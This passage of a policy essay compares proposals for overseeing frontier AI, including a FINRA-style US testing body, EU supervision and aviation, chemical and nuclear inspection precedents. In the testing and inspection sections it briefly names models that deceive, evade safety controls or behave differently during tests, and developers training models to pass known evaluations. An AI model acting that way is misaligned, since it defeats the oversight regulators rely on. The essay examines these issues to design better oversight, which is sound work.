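OpenAI's later *A blueprint for a federal framework* recommends that the US federal government build on state laws by creating bodies able to evaluate frontier systems and identify emerging risks. It still calls for international cooperation, but OpenAI now wants the federal government to do most of what it once wanted an international authority to do.

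Ho, Barnhart, Trager and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, treat oversight of states and oversight of companies as different degrees of intrusion. The mildest option is self-reporting. A more intrusive agency would check whether jurisdictions adopt good rules and enforce them, and the most intrusive would detect and inspect large data centres. The authors expect more intrusive monitoring to be harder to agree on, and they do not choose among the options. They assume that any such organisation depends on states adopting its standards or accepting its monitoring, and the incentives they suggest, such as access to AI technology and computing power, are also aimed at states. An inspector under this scheme could visit a company's data centre only if the government had joined.

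Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose a single, highly secure laboratory instead of licensed private frontier developers. No other institution in the world could train models above a compute threshold, which they suggest setting at 10^24 FLOP. Member states, rather than MAGIC itself, would enforce the ban by ordering cloud-computing companies to stop larger runs, and would verify one another's enforcement. Hausenloy et al. argue that this would need no new domestic monitoring, since cloud companies already track the size of training runs. That is convincing for a developer that rents its chips, but one that owns its data centre would have to report on itself, so the state would need inspectors or some other independent check. The paper does not address whether the moratorium is politically feasible.

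ControlAI's plan, *A Narrow Path*, also begins with states. In its first phase, countries would pass laws and set up institutions to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years, and national regulators would run the licensing system. International institutions would come in the next phase, mainly to stop rivalry between countries from undoing the national measures. Companies would therefore deal with their own country's regulator, whose independence from the government would matter a great deal and would be hard to guarantee in China. Another commenter objected that monitoring large data centres does little to stop progress in algorithms. The MIRI proposal includes restrictions on research for the same reason.

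The MIRI draft is the most intrusive of these designs in practice, but legally it too binds only states. Each party promises not to carry out banned training and "not to permit any entity within its jurisdiction" to do so. It must also create or empower a domestic agency to enforce the research restrictions. So although foreign inspectors could stop a company's training run, the company would be obeying its own country's law. Scher and colleagues accept that governments do not yet have the political will for such a treaty, and they propose to build up to it in stages.

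An agency with no legal power could still enter laboratories by invitation. Gabriel Accascina, a former manager at the UN Development Programme, proposes a small UN unit, assembled partly from the UN's existing computing centre, to evaluate models before release. Developers already let the British and American institutes test their models under voluntary agreements, and he thinks they would extend these agreements to the UN because they want the world's trust. He admits that neither the United States nor China shows much interest in opening its laboratories. The unit could start much sooner than a treaty body, but a company could choose which models to submit and end the arrangement if the results became embarrassing.

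### The Hassabis plan

The plan Hassabis published in July 2026 has attracted more industry support than the others. He proposes that the United States set up a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American brokers under government supervision. AI companies would probably provide most of the money, because the body would need to pay leading experts and buy enough computing power for large-scale tests. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. Hassabis told Axios that independent members should have a majority, and that he wanted the body to be working before the end of the year.

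The body would choose the benchmarks that define a frontier model and update its tests often, perhaps every three months at first. Developers would help design the early tests. Later, the body would write its own and keep them secret so that companies could not train their models to pass them. The tests could look for signs of deception and attempts to get around safety controls, as well as dangerous knowledge of cyberattacks and biology. The body would encourage frontier developers to vet key staff, protect their systems and publish technical details of their models.

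Under Hassabis's proposal, companies would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States, which would effectively make the scheme a licence. Hassabis does not set a pass mark or explain what would happen if the testers needed more than 30 days. He suggests that the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger became serious enough.

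The review would not have prevented the July incident at Hugging Face, and neither would any other check made only at release. The body's advice on internal security might have helped, but companies would not be required to follow it.

The body would be American, although newspapers described the plan as a global watchdog. The United States would create it, and its power would come from US control over access to the American market. A French or Chinese company would have to submit a model for testing only if it wanted to sell that model in the United States, and it would not have to admit inspectors at home. This is conditional market access applied to individual models instead of whole countries. Since few large developers would give up American customers, the body could influence companies in many countries without a treaty. Hassabis hopes that other governments would later use its work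 as the starting point for shared international standards.

Until they did, other countries would have little influence over it. TechCentral, a South African news site, notes that the plan gives African governments no voice in a body that could decide which models reach their markets. Most governments elsewhere would also have no voice, so they might benefit from the tests but could not change them.

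The plan is vaguest about China. Hassabis wrote that the framework "could" apply to frontier models from any country, although press reports changed this to "would". As TechCentral points out, he does not explain how an American body would make developers such as DeepSeek and Zhipu submit their models. These developers would have to give unreleased models to an organisation that works with US security agencies, and the Chinese government might forbid it. If they refused, the United States could keep their products off its market, but they could still sell elsewhere.

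Open models widen the gap, because a condition of access to the US market has little effect on a developer that gives its model away. Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, argues that security comes from broad access, and he released the company's latest model as open source. American regulators could stop a US cloud company from offering an untested Chinese model, but they would find it much harder to stop individuals from downloading the weights and running the model themselves. Hassabis himself told Axios that within 18 months, open models beyond any government's control could have serious cyber, biological and nuclear capabilities.

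The American side of the plan also faces doubts. According to TechCentral, Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the US Federal Communications Commission, has argued that comparable bodies in finance worked because countries faced real consequences for non-compliance, and that a voluntary standard is only a suggestion. His criticism applies mainly to the voluntary stage and would be much weaker if passing the tests became a legal requirement, but Congress has passed no meaningful federal law on AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *DeepMind chief urges Washington to back global AI watchdog*. The government could also still act on its own. The administration used export controls to suspend Anthropic's models in June, and it could do the same to a model that had passed every test.

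### Altman's forum and Amodei's agency

The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have proposed alternatives. OpenAI's Altman, who praised the Hassabis plan, had called earlier in July for a US-led international forum to set safety standards. The Los Angeles Times describes the two ideas as similar but notes that Hassabis specifies who should sit on the body, who should pay for it and how long a review may take. Altman's forum would involve other countries from the start, so they might accept its standards more readily. But a forum that only sets standards would still need national regulators to apply them. In that respect it is closer to state certification than to direct oversight of companies, although nobody has proposed that it certify states.

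Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with power under an act of Congress to block unsafe models. This is the clearest case of licensing of the three, because an official could stop a release without the industry's agreement. Companies could challenge the agency's decisions in American courts, as they already can with other federal agencies. Like the Hassabis body, the agency could reach foreign developers only through the US market. It would have a stronger legal basis than the Hassabis body, but would probably be harder to achieve. Sriram Krishnan, who was the White House's senior AI adviser until June, told the Financial Times that "there will not be an FDA for AI", referring to the agency that approves medicines. Hassabis's proposal partly avoids that objection by starting with a private body and voluntary tests.

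### The European Commission's powers

The European Commission already supervises AI companies in several member states directly. National authorities enforce much of the EU's AI Act, but the Act gives the Commission exclusive power to supervise developers of general-purpose models. The Commission does this through its AI Office, and its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. Under these rules, Mistral AI answers to the Commission for its models rather than to a French regulator.

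The procedure includes most of the steps that an international agency would need. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has reached, or will reach, the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. It may argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size. The Commission can require the developer to provide documents and information, and can fine it for refusing or giving misleading answers. If the information is not enough to judge compliance, or if there may be a systemic risk, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can ask for access through a programming interface or for the source code. The Commission can then require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Developers can challenge its decisions in the EU's courts.

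The Act does not, however, require a licence. A company can release a model without the Commission's approval, so the Commission might not begin examining the model until the public is already using it. Hassabis's body in its mandatory form, or Amodei's agency, could stop the release.

The Commission needs less help from its member states than a treaty organisation would, because an EU regulation binds companies directly, without a separate law in each country. The member states have accepted this arrangement over decades of integration, and they share a court that can settle disputes. An agency whose members included the United States and China would have neither advantage. The Commission is therefore good evidence that a body above the state can supervise AI companies, but much weaker evidence that rival powers would let one do so.

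Like the body that Hassabis proposes, the European Commission relies on American developers' wish to sell in its market. Developers from outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it, so the Commission has someone to send its demands to. But it cannot send officials into a laboratory in California without American consent.

Information from an American company can still reach EU regulators, as it did after the July incident at Hugging Face. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, OpenAI disclosed the incident to the AI Office as well as to the public. LawAI contrasts this with recent assessments that US state laws may be poorly suited to such incidents. The disclosure is limited evidence of what the Commission can compel, because the incident happened before the Commission's enforcement powers began and OpenAI was also willing to publish its own account.

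## What audits of national regulators detect and miss

Certification is useful only if an outside body can tell an effective regulator from one that just has good laws. Trager and colleagues modelled the IAIO on three bodies that already audit governments: the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's shipping agency, the International Maritime Organization (IMO), and the Financial Action Task Force. ICAO has published detailed results over many years, so aviation offers the best test of whether audits can make this distinction.

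### How ICAO scores a state

ICAO audits how governments supervise aviation but does not certify airlines or aircraft. It began these audits in 1999, after accidents had risen in the late 1980s and 1990s, and had audited 187 of its 193 member states by the end of 2024, according to ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach*. The first audits covered only staff licensing, aircraft operation and airworthiness. In 2005 ICAO added air traffic services, airports and accident investigation.

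Auditors work through a standard list of questions, 790 of them in the audits of 2022 to 2024. Each question belongs to one of eight "critical elements", the functions that ICAO thinks every aviation regulator needs. The state has to prove its answers. If the auditors cannot get enough evidence that the state complies, they mark the answer unsatisfactory. They leave out questions that do not apply, such as those on aircraft design in a country that designs no aircraft. ICAO then calculates a score, which it calls "effective implementation":

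score = satisfactory answers ÷ applicable questions × 100

Every question counts equally. The table gives the average score for each element, in per cent, across the 159 states in ICAO's ten-year comparison.

| Critical element | What auditors look for | 2014 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Legislation | An aviation law that gives inspectors access and allows enforcement | 73.9 | 78.3 |
| 2. Regulations | Detailed national rules in line with ICAO's standards | 65.8 | 74.9 |
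| 3. State system | Authorities with clear duties, enough staff and enough money | 60.8 | 72.6 |
| 4. Qualified staff | Minimum qualifications and regular training | 48.5 | 63.2 |
| 5. Guidance and tools | Manuals, equipment and safety information for inspectors | 63.8 | 71.7 |
| 6. Licensing | Checks on people and companies before they may operate | 69.4 | 74.0 |
| 7. Surveillance | Continuing inspections of licence holders | 58.6 | 63.1 |
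| 8. Resolution of safety issues | Action, including penalties, to get faults fixed | 55.1 | 57.1 |

The overall average rose from about 62% to 69%, but governments improved mainly at preparing to regulate. Scores for the first five elements rose by 9.6 points on average, while those for licensing, surveillance and resolving safety issues rose by only 3.7. An assessor who read only statutes would miss most of the weaknesses in these later elements. In western and central Africa, states averaged 83% for legislation in 2024 but 36% for resolving safety issues. Worldwide, about 40% of states lacked procedures for fining, restricting or suspending airlines that fail to correct faults in time.

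A good result can also go out of date. ICAO compared successive audits of the same states since 2014. Scores rose in 50 cases, by 21 points on average, and fell in 39, by 15 points on average. ICAO takes the net gain of about five points as a sign that audits help, which may be right. But because scores fell in 44% of the comparisons, other governments should be careful about relying on old scores.

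Many scores are old, because ICAO completed only 36 full audits in the three years to 2024. At that rate, it would need 16 years to audit all its members. It chooses states partly by risk and makes shorter visits between full audits, so weak regulators probably do not wait that long. But it had only 114 auditors on its roster, its staff could not meet the demand for audits and other checks, and states postponed ten planned activities.

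At least part of the audit results is public. Every member state had agreed by mid-2008 to let ICAO publish them, according to Flight Safety Foundation (2008), although the published part may be only a one-page chart.

### How a state can score 90% and hardly inspect its airlines

Suppose 700 questions apply to a state and it answers 630 of them satisfactorily. Its score is 90%, far above the world average. But all 70 failures concern surveillance, on which there are 100 questions, so the state scores 30% for surveillance and 100% for everything else. It checks airlines carefully before it licenses them but hardly checks them afterward. Another state that failed a tenth of the questions in every element would also score 90%, though its inspectors would be doing most of their job.

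ICAO partly deals with this by publishing additional scores for its members. One combines licensing, surveillance and resolution. If those elements account for 300 of the 700 questions, the invented state gets 230 right and scores 77%, which still looks respectable. Another covers "priority" questions, those with a significant effect on operational safety. If 50 of the 70 failures are among 150 priority questions, the state scores 67% on them, which is a clearer warning. But only the separate surveillance score shows how bad the problem is.

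ICAO can also raise a *significant safety concern* against a state, whatever its score. It does so when the state lets the holder of a licence or approval keep using it without meeting the minimum requirements, and this creates an immediate risk to international aviation. But auditors must first find the dangerous licence holder, and a regulator that seldom inspects its airlines may have no record of the fault.

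An IAIO would have the same problem if it averaged its findings. A state might have exemplary laws, well-trained staff and a careful licensing procedure, yet never check whether a developer trained the model it had described. The IAIO could avoid this by setting a minimum for each function and refusing to certify any state that fell below one of them.

### The American ratings of foreign regulators

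Through its International Aviation Safety Assessment programme, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) judges for itself whether other countries' regulators meet ICAO standards. If a regulator does not, the FAA can prohibit that country's airlines from operating in the United States. The FAA rates each country as a whole, so a well-run airline can be barred because its country's regulator is poor.

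The FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment Assessor’s Checklist Specific Operating Regulations* (2025) deals only with regulations, the second of ICAO's eight elements. For each item, assessors decide whether the country meets ICAO standards. For example, they ask officials to describe the legal method for suspending or revoking an airline's certificate. A good answer establishes that the regulator has this power, but the assessors have to look elsewhere to find out whether it has ever used it.

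FAA ratings put pressure on governments. The FAA downgraded Mexico in May 2021 and later restored its rating, according to The Express Tribune. Until then, Mexican airlines could keep their existing US flights but could not add new ones. A working paper published by ICAO describes how airlines under such restrictions often press their governments to comply. The American programme therefore attaches consequences to its ratings that an ICAO score lacks, but one government, which has airlines of its own, makes the decision.

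### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA is also a good test of what auditors can learn about a capable regulator. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, flight-control software reacted to a wrong reading from a single sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down. The FAA had approved the aircraft in 2017 and had left much of the detailed checking to Boeing employees it had authorised to act on its behalf.

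The United States scored 91 out of 100 in its last ICAO audit before the 737 MAX crashes, when the global average was 56, according to AINonline's *ICAO gives U.S. high marks for safety* (2008). The FAA's acting head, Robert Sturgell, said that the audit "validates our systems approach to safety", as Occupational Health & Safety's *U.S. Aviation System Shines in ICAO Audit* (2008) reported. But the auditors had visited in 2007, ten years before the FAA approved the MAX, and ICAO did not audit the country again until 2024. The problem with the MAX therefore arose when no auditors were there to detect it, and anyone who relied on the score in 2017 was using ten-year-old information.

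An ICAO audit during the review of the MAX might have found signs of weak supervision. ICAO's surveillance element requires regulators to supervise the people they designate to carry out safety checks. Auditors could have asked how many FAA engineers supervised Boeing's staff, which decisions the FAA had delegated to Boeing, and how often the engineers had disagreed with Boeing. Too few engineers or no disagreements would have been a warning. ICAO still lists the supervision of delegated airworthiness work as a common weakness, although it reports that fewer than half of states lack an effective process.

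Auditors would have been much less likely to find the fault in the software. For the audit in July 2024, ICAO sent 12 auditors from 10 countries to the United States for two weeks to cover 790 questions, according to AVweb's *ICAO Launches Probe Of U.S. Aviation Safety Infrastructure*. That is about 66 questions for each auditor, or six or seven every working day. Nobody on that schedule could repeat the safety analysis of even one aircraft. If a manufacturer gives the regulator an incomplete account of its software, the regulator's files will also be incomplete, even if they are well kept.

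The country under audit also has time to prepare. Before the 2007 audit, the United States planned to assess itself using ICAO's published questions. In slides published by ICAO, American officials said they prepared for the 2024 audit by making training videos for staff, looking for weak points and acting on them. Audits are partly meant to prompt this work, which can fix real weaknesses, but regulators can also learn to satisfy auditors. ICAO found that guidance for inspectors of air navigation services often copies ICAO's audit questions without explaining what the inspectors should check or how.

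Other countries had let the MAX fly largely because they trusted the FAA's approval. After the second crash, China and the European Union grounded the aircraft before the United States did. States certified by an IAIO would have to trust one another's regulators in the same way. The MAX case is a strong reason for each state to keep the power to suspend foreign AI models.

### Maritime audits

The IMO audits how well governments carry out its treaties on safety at sea and pollution. The audits cover a government's responsibilities for ships that fly its flag, foreign ships in its ports and its own coastal waters. They aim to make states apply the rules consistently and to help them improve, so the auditors produce findings for the state to correct rather than award a pass or a certificate.

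The IMO cannot punish a state that ignores audit findings. Trager and colleagues argue that the audits still matter because other states use the information to decide which ships to inspect, delay or turn away. They add that the economic consequences of noncompliance can be "serious and far reaching". But they take that phrase from an IMO page about maritime security, so it is only indirect evidence about the audits.

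Shipping has the same weakness as the FAA's oversight of Boeing. Many states let private classification societies survey the ships under their flag, and shipowners pay those societies. An auditor can check whether the state supervises the societies, but will learn little about the condition of any particular ship. Port inspectors can board a ship and check its condition themselves, which gives other governments some protection if the flag state's paperwork is misleading.

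Trager and colleagues give no figures for safety at sea before and after the audits began. Shipping is therefore good evidence that governments will accept such audits, but it provides little evidence about whether the audits prevent accidents.

### Money-laundering laws and their results

The Financial Action Task Force distinguishes laws from results better than ICAO's overall score does. Its assessors rate a country's *technical compliance*, meaning whether it has the laws and powers that the Task Force's 40 recommendations require. They separately rate *effectiveness* against eleven outcomes, which include investigating money laundering and prosecuting the people responsible. A country that requires banks to report suspicious payments, but whose police never read the reports, can rate well on technical compliance and badly on effectiveness.

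Trager and colleagues cite the Task Force as a success because 76% of countries complied with its recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012. Both figures come from a 2022 report by the Task Force and measure technical compliance. In the same report, the Task Force warned that many countries still struggled to act effectively, for example against complex cross-border schemes and anonymous shell companies. It has put more emphasis on effectiveness in the round of reviews that began in 2024.

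The rise to 76% is still impressive. Governments changed many laws in ten years, partly to stay off the Task Force's grey and black lists. But we can't infer from the rise that criminals now launder less money. Trager and colleagues concede in a footnote that trends in money laundering, and therefore the Task Force's effectiveness, are hard to assess. Launderers hide what they do, so a rise in detected cases could mean more crime or better police work.

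ICAO's figures fit the same pattern, since legislation scores higher than surveillance or resolution. In both fields, international reviewers seem to have had more success getting governments to adopt rules than to enforce them. An IAIO that counted statutes would probably report fast progress in its first years, even though governments might be doing little to enforce those statutes.

### Did the audits make flying safer?

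Trager and colleagues also point out that air accidents fell from 41 in 1944, when governments agreed to found ICAO, to 23 in 2019, while passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. Even a thousandfold growth in passengers would mean that accidents per passenger fell by a factor of almost 1,800.

Audits can account for only a small part of the improvement in air safety between 1944 and 2019, because ICAO did not begin them until 1999. By then, jet engines had replaced piston engines, radar had spread, and airlines were training their pilots better. 1944 is also an odd starting point because it was in the middle of a world war. Trager and colleagues more plausibly credit the ICAO system as a whole, which includes common standards and help for weaker regulators. But the IAIO would depend on audits in particular, and we can learn almost nothing about them from the 1944 and 2019 figures.

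ICAO takes the lowest rate of fatal accidents between 1975 and 1999, applies it to the growing traffic of later years, and compares the result with the number of accidents that actually happened. The actual number has fallen, while the projected number grows with traffic. But this projection assumes that safety would have stopped improving without the audits, when aircraft and training would surely have kept improving to some degree. ICAO itself credits the audits only in combination with other causes, including better technology.

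An ICAO analysis described by Flight Safety Foundation (2007) provides somewhat better evidence. It linked regional accident rates to weaknesses in licensing, surveillance and the resolution of safety problems, which supports the idea that oversight matters. However, regions with weak regulators often also have poorer airports and older aircraft, and a simple correlation cannot separate these causes. A better study would track states' accident rates before and after their audits and compare them with rates in states that ICAO had not yet audited.

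Regulators have probably improved. In the 2007 analysis, 68% of the audited states had no formal programme for monitoring airlines. In the 2022–2024 results, 45% had not finished setting up a comprehensive one. The two figures are not strictly comparable, partly because ICAO had completed only 61 audits under its broader method by July 2007. Audits seem to have pushed governments towards better oversight, which seems to have prevented some accidents, but nobody has shown how many.

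### What carries over to AI

Even in aviation, governments are slow to adopt new standards. ICAO adopted rules on fatigue among air traffic controllers in 2016, and they took effect in 2020. By the end of 2024, only 52% of states had set the required limits, and 30% could show that they monitored whether controllers' employers followed them. A third of states still had trouble establishing full procedures for updating their aviation laws in time. Eight years would be too long for AI regulators, because the compute threshold in the IAIO proposal was out of date within three.

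An AI auditor would also have weaker standards. Investigators have spent decades tracing air crashes to their causes, and regulators have turned many of the lessons into rules. Nothing similar exists for frontier AI. There have been few serious incidents to learn from, and most of the safety tests that governments ask for do not specify what counts as failure. A state could satisfy an auditor on every question and still let a dangerous model through because nobody knew to ask about the danger. For the first years at least, an AI certificate would be weaker evidence of safety than a comparable aviation score.

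AI regulators would probably also be harder to staff than aviation authorities. About 45% of states do not ensure that their aviation authorities can recruit and keep enough qualified technical staff, and high pay in the industry makes this worse. AI companies pay exceptionally well, and regulators would compete with them for a much smaller group of specialists.

An IAIO would have far fewer important regulators to examine than ICAO, which spreads its 12 full audits a year over 193 countries. If six states had frontier developers, 12 audits a year would cover each of them twice. Auditors could also spend more time on each regulator, since even a busy one would oversee only a handful of frontier models.

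Auditors should examine individual models. AI regulators are likely to depend on the companies they supervise at least as much as the FAA depended on Boeing, because developers know the most about their models and run many of the tests themselves. An auditor who checked only the regulator's procedures would probably miss a mistake like the FAA's certification of the 737 MAX. Auditors should instead pick one or two models that the regulator had approved, trace the evidence back to the original tests, and have independent experts repeat the most important ones. They would need access to the models, or would have to watch the national regulator rerun the tests. Either way, foreigners would see some of what the developer and its government most want to keep secret.

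## Sovereignty and trade secrets under each model

Governments often cite sovereignty when they reject international agencies, but the word covers several powers that a state could keep or give up separately. A government may care about writing its own AI rules, deciding who enters a laboratory on its territory, keeping its companies' methods secret, or making the final decision on whether a company may release a model. Certification and direct oversight limit each of these powers to different degrees.

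| Power | Jurisdictional certification | Direct oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the rules | The agency sets a minimum, and the state chooses the legal means | The agency sets rules for companies, and the state makes them binding |
| Entering premises | Auditors visit the regulator, and enter a company only if the state agrees | Inspectors enter laboratories and data centres |
| Learning secrets | Auditors see as much of the regulator's files as the state shows them | Inspectors see test results and perhaps code, weights or training records |
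| Deciding a company's fate | The national regulator and courts decide | The agency decides, and a state carries out the decision |

Certifying states leaves each state more control over its companies, but not necessarily over its laws. To keep its certificate, a state must adopt every change to the standard, including changes it opposed. In the strictest version of the 2023 proposal, it must also write the agreed trade restrictions into its own law, which gives up some of its control over trade policy. An agency that tested only a few models for a few dangers could leave national legislators freer, even though its inspections would be far more intrusive.

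How much a state stands to lose also depends on what it has to protect. A country without frontier developers has no frontier laboratories to inspect, so it loses little. Trager and colleagues suggest that some governments would ask the IAIO to monitor their companies because the governments' own computer security is too weak to protect the data. Inspections in the United States and China would expose some of those countries' most valuable technology.

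### The case for starting with a weak agency

Erdélyi and Goldsmith (2020), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Proposal for a Global Solution*, conclude from these drawbacks that an AI agency should begin with very little power. They base this on the distinction between hard and soft law. Hard law is precise and binding, and it gives a third party authority to interpret and apply it. Soft law lacks at least one of these features, so states can agree on it faster, change it more easily and keep more of their autonomy.

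Erdélyi and Goldsmith admit that much about AI calls for hard law. Violations would be hard to detect, states would be tempted to cheat for competitive advantage, and one country's policy would affect others. They think an agency with binding powers to make rules, settle disputes and enforce its decisions would suit the problem better in the long run. But military AI and some kinds of data mining bear on national security, and states have historically been cautious about sharing information on such important technologies. Governments also knew too little about AI to commit to detailed rules.

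They therefore propose an informal organisation in a neutral country, with a small administration, that would issue non-binding recommendations, guidelines and standards. States could give it more power later, once they understood the technology and one another better.

This argument is persuasive about what governments would accept, but less persuasive about what would happen next. Erdélyi and Goldsmith acknowledge that soft law only sometimes leads to hard law, and that its main weakness is that states feel less pressure to comply. They also wanted the organisation to start before governments adopted diverging policies that would be politically difficult to undo. Governments have since adopted many such policies, as the definitions and testing rules in the twenty-jurisdiction study show. A weak agency could still compare test methods and collect incident reports, but it could do nothing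 if a government refused to share what it knew.

### National regulators as a firewall

Trager and colleagues try to reduce this drawback in a different way, by keeping foreign officials away from the companies. They expect that an international agency scrutinising the most advanced developers would probably spread their secrets, because checking that a model is safe is likely to require knowing how the developer built it. These secrets include algorithms, data preparation methods and training settings. The agency's staff could learn them through their work or by accident, and hackers could copy whatever the agency stored.

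Under certification, the national regulator would handle this material and give the IAIO only what it needed to judge the regulator. Trager and colleagues call such a regulator a "firewall". This arrangement would also limit the damage from a theft, since a spy inside one regulator could steal the secrets of that country's companies, while one inside a central inspectorate might reach those of every frontier developer in the world. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that hackers could still break into national regulators.

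A government could use the same barrier to hide lax supervision of a *national champion*, a company it favours as a source of national strength. Suppose a regulator's testers find that the champion's new model can help attack power grids. The developer promises a repair, and the regulator approves the model without checking that the repair works. When the IAIO's auditors arrive, the regulator tells them in a two-page summary that the developer has dealt with all serious findings. It withholds the full report, saying that the report would reveal how the developer trained the model.

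That may well be true, but an honest regulator with a sound approval would produce the same summary and withhold the same report, so the auditors could not tell the two apart. Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, compared his agency's work to inspecting lifts, and said that a sign saying the owner of the house had inspected the lift might not be as credible as one from an outside inspector. Trager and colleagues quote him to explain why a state might invite the IAIO to monitor its companies. His remark is also an argument against letting each state decide whether to invite it.

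Auditors who watched the regulator rerun its tests could avoid part of the problem, because they would often need to see only the questions put to the model and its answers, which reveal little about its training. But Trager and colleagues note that some evaluations need access to a model's internals or training environment. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence institute RUSI, argues that outside evaluators will need more access as models become more sophisticated. If so, auditors who saw only questions and answers would resolve fewer doubts as models advanced.

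### Secrets needed to write the standards

Even if the IAIO never inspected a company, it might need secret information to write good standards, as the difficulty of setting a compute threshold shows. It could then leak that information.

Suppose a company's new algorithm made a lower threshold necessary. If the home state told the IAIO, competitors and hostile governments might learn about the algorithm. If the state kept the algorithm secret, the threshold would be too high for any other developer that made the same discovery. Trager and colleagues reply that supervision by the home state might be enough until the idea starts to spread. That is reasonable if the home state would notice when a foreign developer caught up, but that developer would have the same reasons for secrecy.

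More broadly, they reply that many useful standards don't require such secrets. An agency could specify how to test a model for bias, or whether it gives instructions for terrorism or coerces its users, without knowing how the developer trained it. They point out that the Alignment Research Center, an independent group, had already run related tests on models from OpenAI and Anthropic. This shows that outsiders can run such tests, but because the Center had deep technical expertise, it doesn't show that an agency of generalists could.

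For standards that do depend on secrets, Trager and colleagues suggest copying how the IAEA handles intelligence. After the 1991 Gulf War, it emerged that Iraq had hidden nuclear sites from the agency. The IAEA then decided to consider material from national intelligence services when assessing a country's nuclear programme, while keeping its own ability to verify that material. To reassure the services, it had staff sign non-disclosure agreements, let only a few of them see the intelligence, punished breaches and improved its physical and computer security. Governments could also brief the director general in private, and powerful states used the selection process to make sure they trusted the person chosen.

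In a 2019 study, Allison Carnegie, who also co-wrote the IAIO proposal, and Austin Carson argue that these precautions led governments to share more. But confidentiality makes sharing safer without giving governments a reason to share. Those governments already had a reason, because they were mostly sharing intelligence about other countries and wanted the IAEA to act on it. To help write an AI standard, the United States would have to reveal what its own companies had discovered, and might gain only a stricter rule for those companies.

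Trager and colleagues expect that leading states will sometimes refuse to share information even when the public would benefit. In that case, a state could recommend a standard to the IAIO without explaining the technical reason for it, though other members might find the recommendation less convincing. A leading state could also run its own checks on foreign regulators, as the FAA does in aviation. Or a group of allies could set standards together, since they would trust one another with more information, but those standards would have less legitimacy and weaker compliance elsewhere. Trager and colleagues conclude that these measures would ease the problem but probably not solve it.

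### Inspectors in chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is the best precedent for sending international inspectors into private companies. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects plants that handle chemicals on the treaty's lists. It also inspects plants that make large amounts of other organic chemicals, because some of these plants could switch to making weapons.

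Every member state must have a *national authority*, an office that deals with the OPCW on the state's behalf. Companies report their chemicals to their government, which passes declarations on to the OPCW, and officials accompany the inspectors. The national authority therefore acts partly as a firewall between companies and the OPCW, but it cannot keep inspectors out of the plants. For an ordinary organic chemical plant, the OPCW gives five days' notice and normally has 24 hours to inspect. In the years before the Covid pandemic, it carried out 241 industry inspections a year, choosing from several thousand eligible plants.

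The treaty protects secrets through *managed access*. The host can remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers, and ask inspectors to choose a few rooms at random instead of seeing them all. If it hides something relevant to a suspected violation, it must make every reasonable effort to resolve the suspicion another way. Inspectors can also set their chemical analysis to report only whether listed substances are present, so they do not learn the recipes for the plant's other products.

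An AI agency could copy this last idea by running a secret test on the developer's own machines and taking away only the result. This would work best for a narrow question, such as whether a model can carry out a specified cyberattack. A chemist looking for nerve agent has a list of molecules to check for, but nobody has a comparable list of everything a frontier model might do wrong.

The chemical treaty is a less encouraging precedent for investigating suspected cheating. Any member can demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member state, but no government did so in the treaty's first 25 years. The US Congress also weakened the treaty at home with a 1998 law that lets the president refuse an inspection he thinks may threaten national security and forbids inspectors to send samples abroad for analysis. Routine inspections still take place in the United States, so companies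 and governments can accept foreign inspectors.

### Inspectors in nuclear plants

Under Non-Proliferation Treaty safeguards, a country without nuclear weapons first declares its nuclear material and the design of its plants to the IAEA. It also keeps national accounts of the material, which inspectors compare with the plants' records. The inspectors count and weigh items, take samples, and install seals and cameras. In recent years they have made roughly 3,000 field visits a year.

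After the discoveries in Iraq, the IAEA also drew up an optional additional agreement. States that join must make wider declarations and let inspectors visit more places, often at 24 hours' notice. Like the chemical treaty, the agreement allows managed access to protect commercial secrets.

Uranium enrichment plants are an example of how inspections can be designed to protect a valuable secret. A centrifuge's design is worth a great deal to a competitor, and even more to a government that wants a bomb. In the early 1980s, six countries with an interest in the technology agreed on rules with the IAEA and Euratom, the European nuclear agency. Inspectors could enter the centrifuge halls a limited number of times, with about two hours' notice, and operators could hide sensitive parts. Brazil went further in 2004, when it put panels around the centrifuges at its Resende plant and refused to let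 inspectors see them. After months of argument, the two sides agreed that inspectors could see the surrounding pipes but not the centrifuges.

This was workable because inspectors can learn most of what they need from the uranium that enters and leaves the plant. The nearest equivalent in AI would be to measure a data centre's compute use and test the finished model, without examining the algorithm. These checks would help an agency enforce a compute limit, but would be much less useful for detecting whether a developer had trained a model to behave differently during tests.

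The nuclear record also supports the fear of leaks. According to Trager and colleagues, less advanced states are believed to have used the IAEA to discover technological secrets. Powerful states can misuse inspections too. In 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used a separate UN inspection mission in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. China and the United States would each have reason to fear similar spying by the other's nationals on an AI inspectorate.

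The most important limit of the nuclear precedent is that inspections mainly bind countries without nuclear weapons. The five nuclear-weapon states that the treaty recognises, including the United States and China, open only the civilian plants they choose to offer, and the IAEA inspects a few of those. Trager and colleagues cite this difference as one reason nuclear-style inspections could be harder to apply to AI. An AI agency that exempted the United States and China would miss most frontier developers. Many states have accepted intrusive IAEA inspections, but this is little evidence of whether the leading powers would accept them for their own most advanced technology.

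### The American block on British testing

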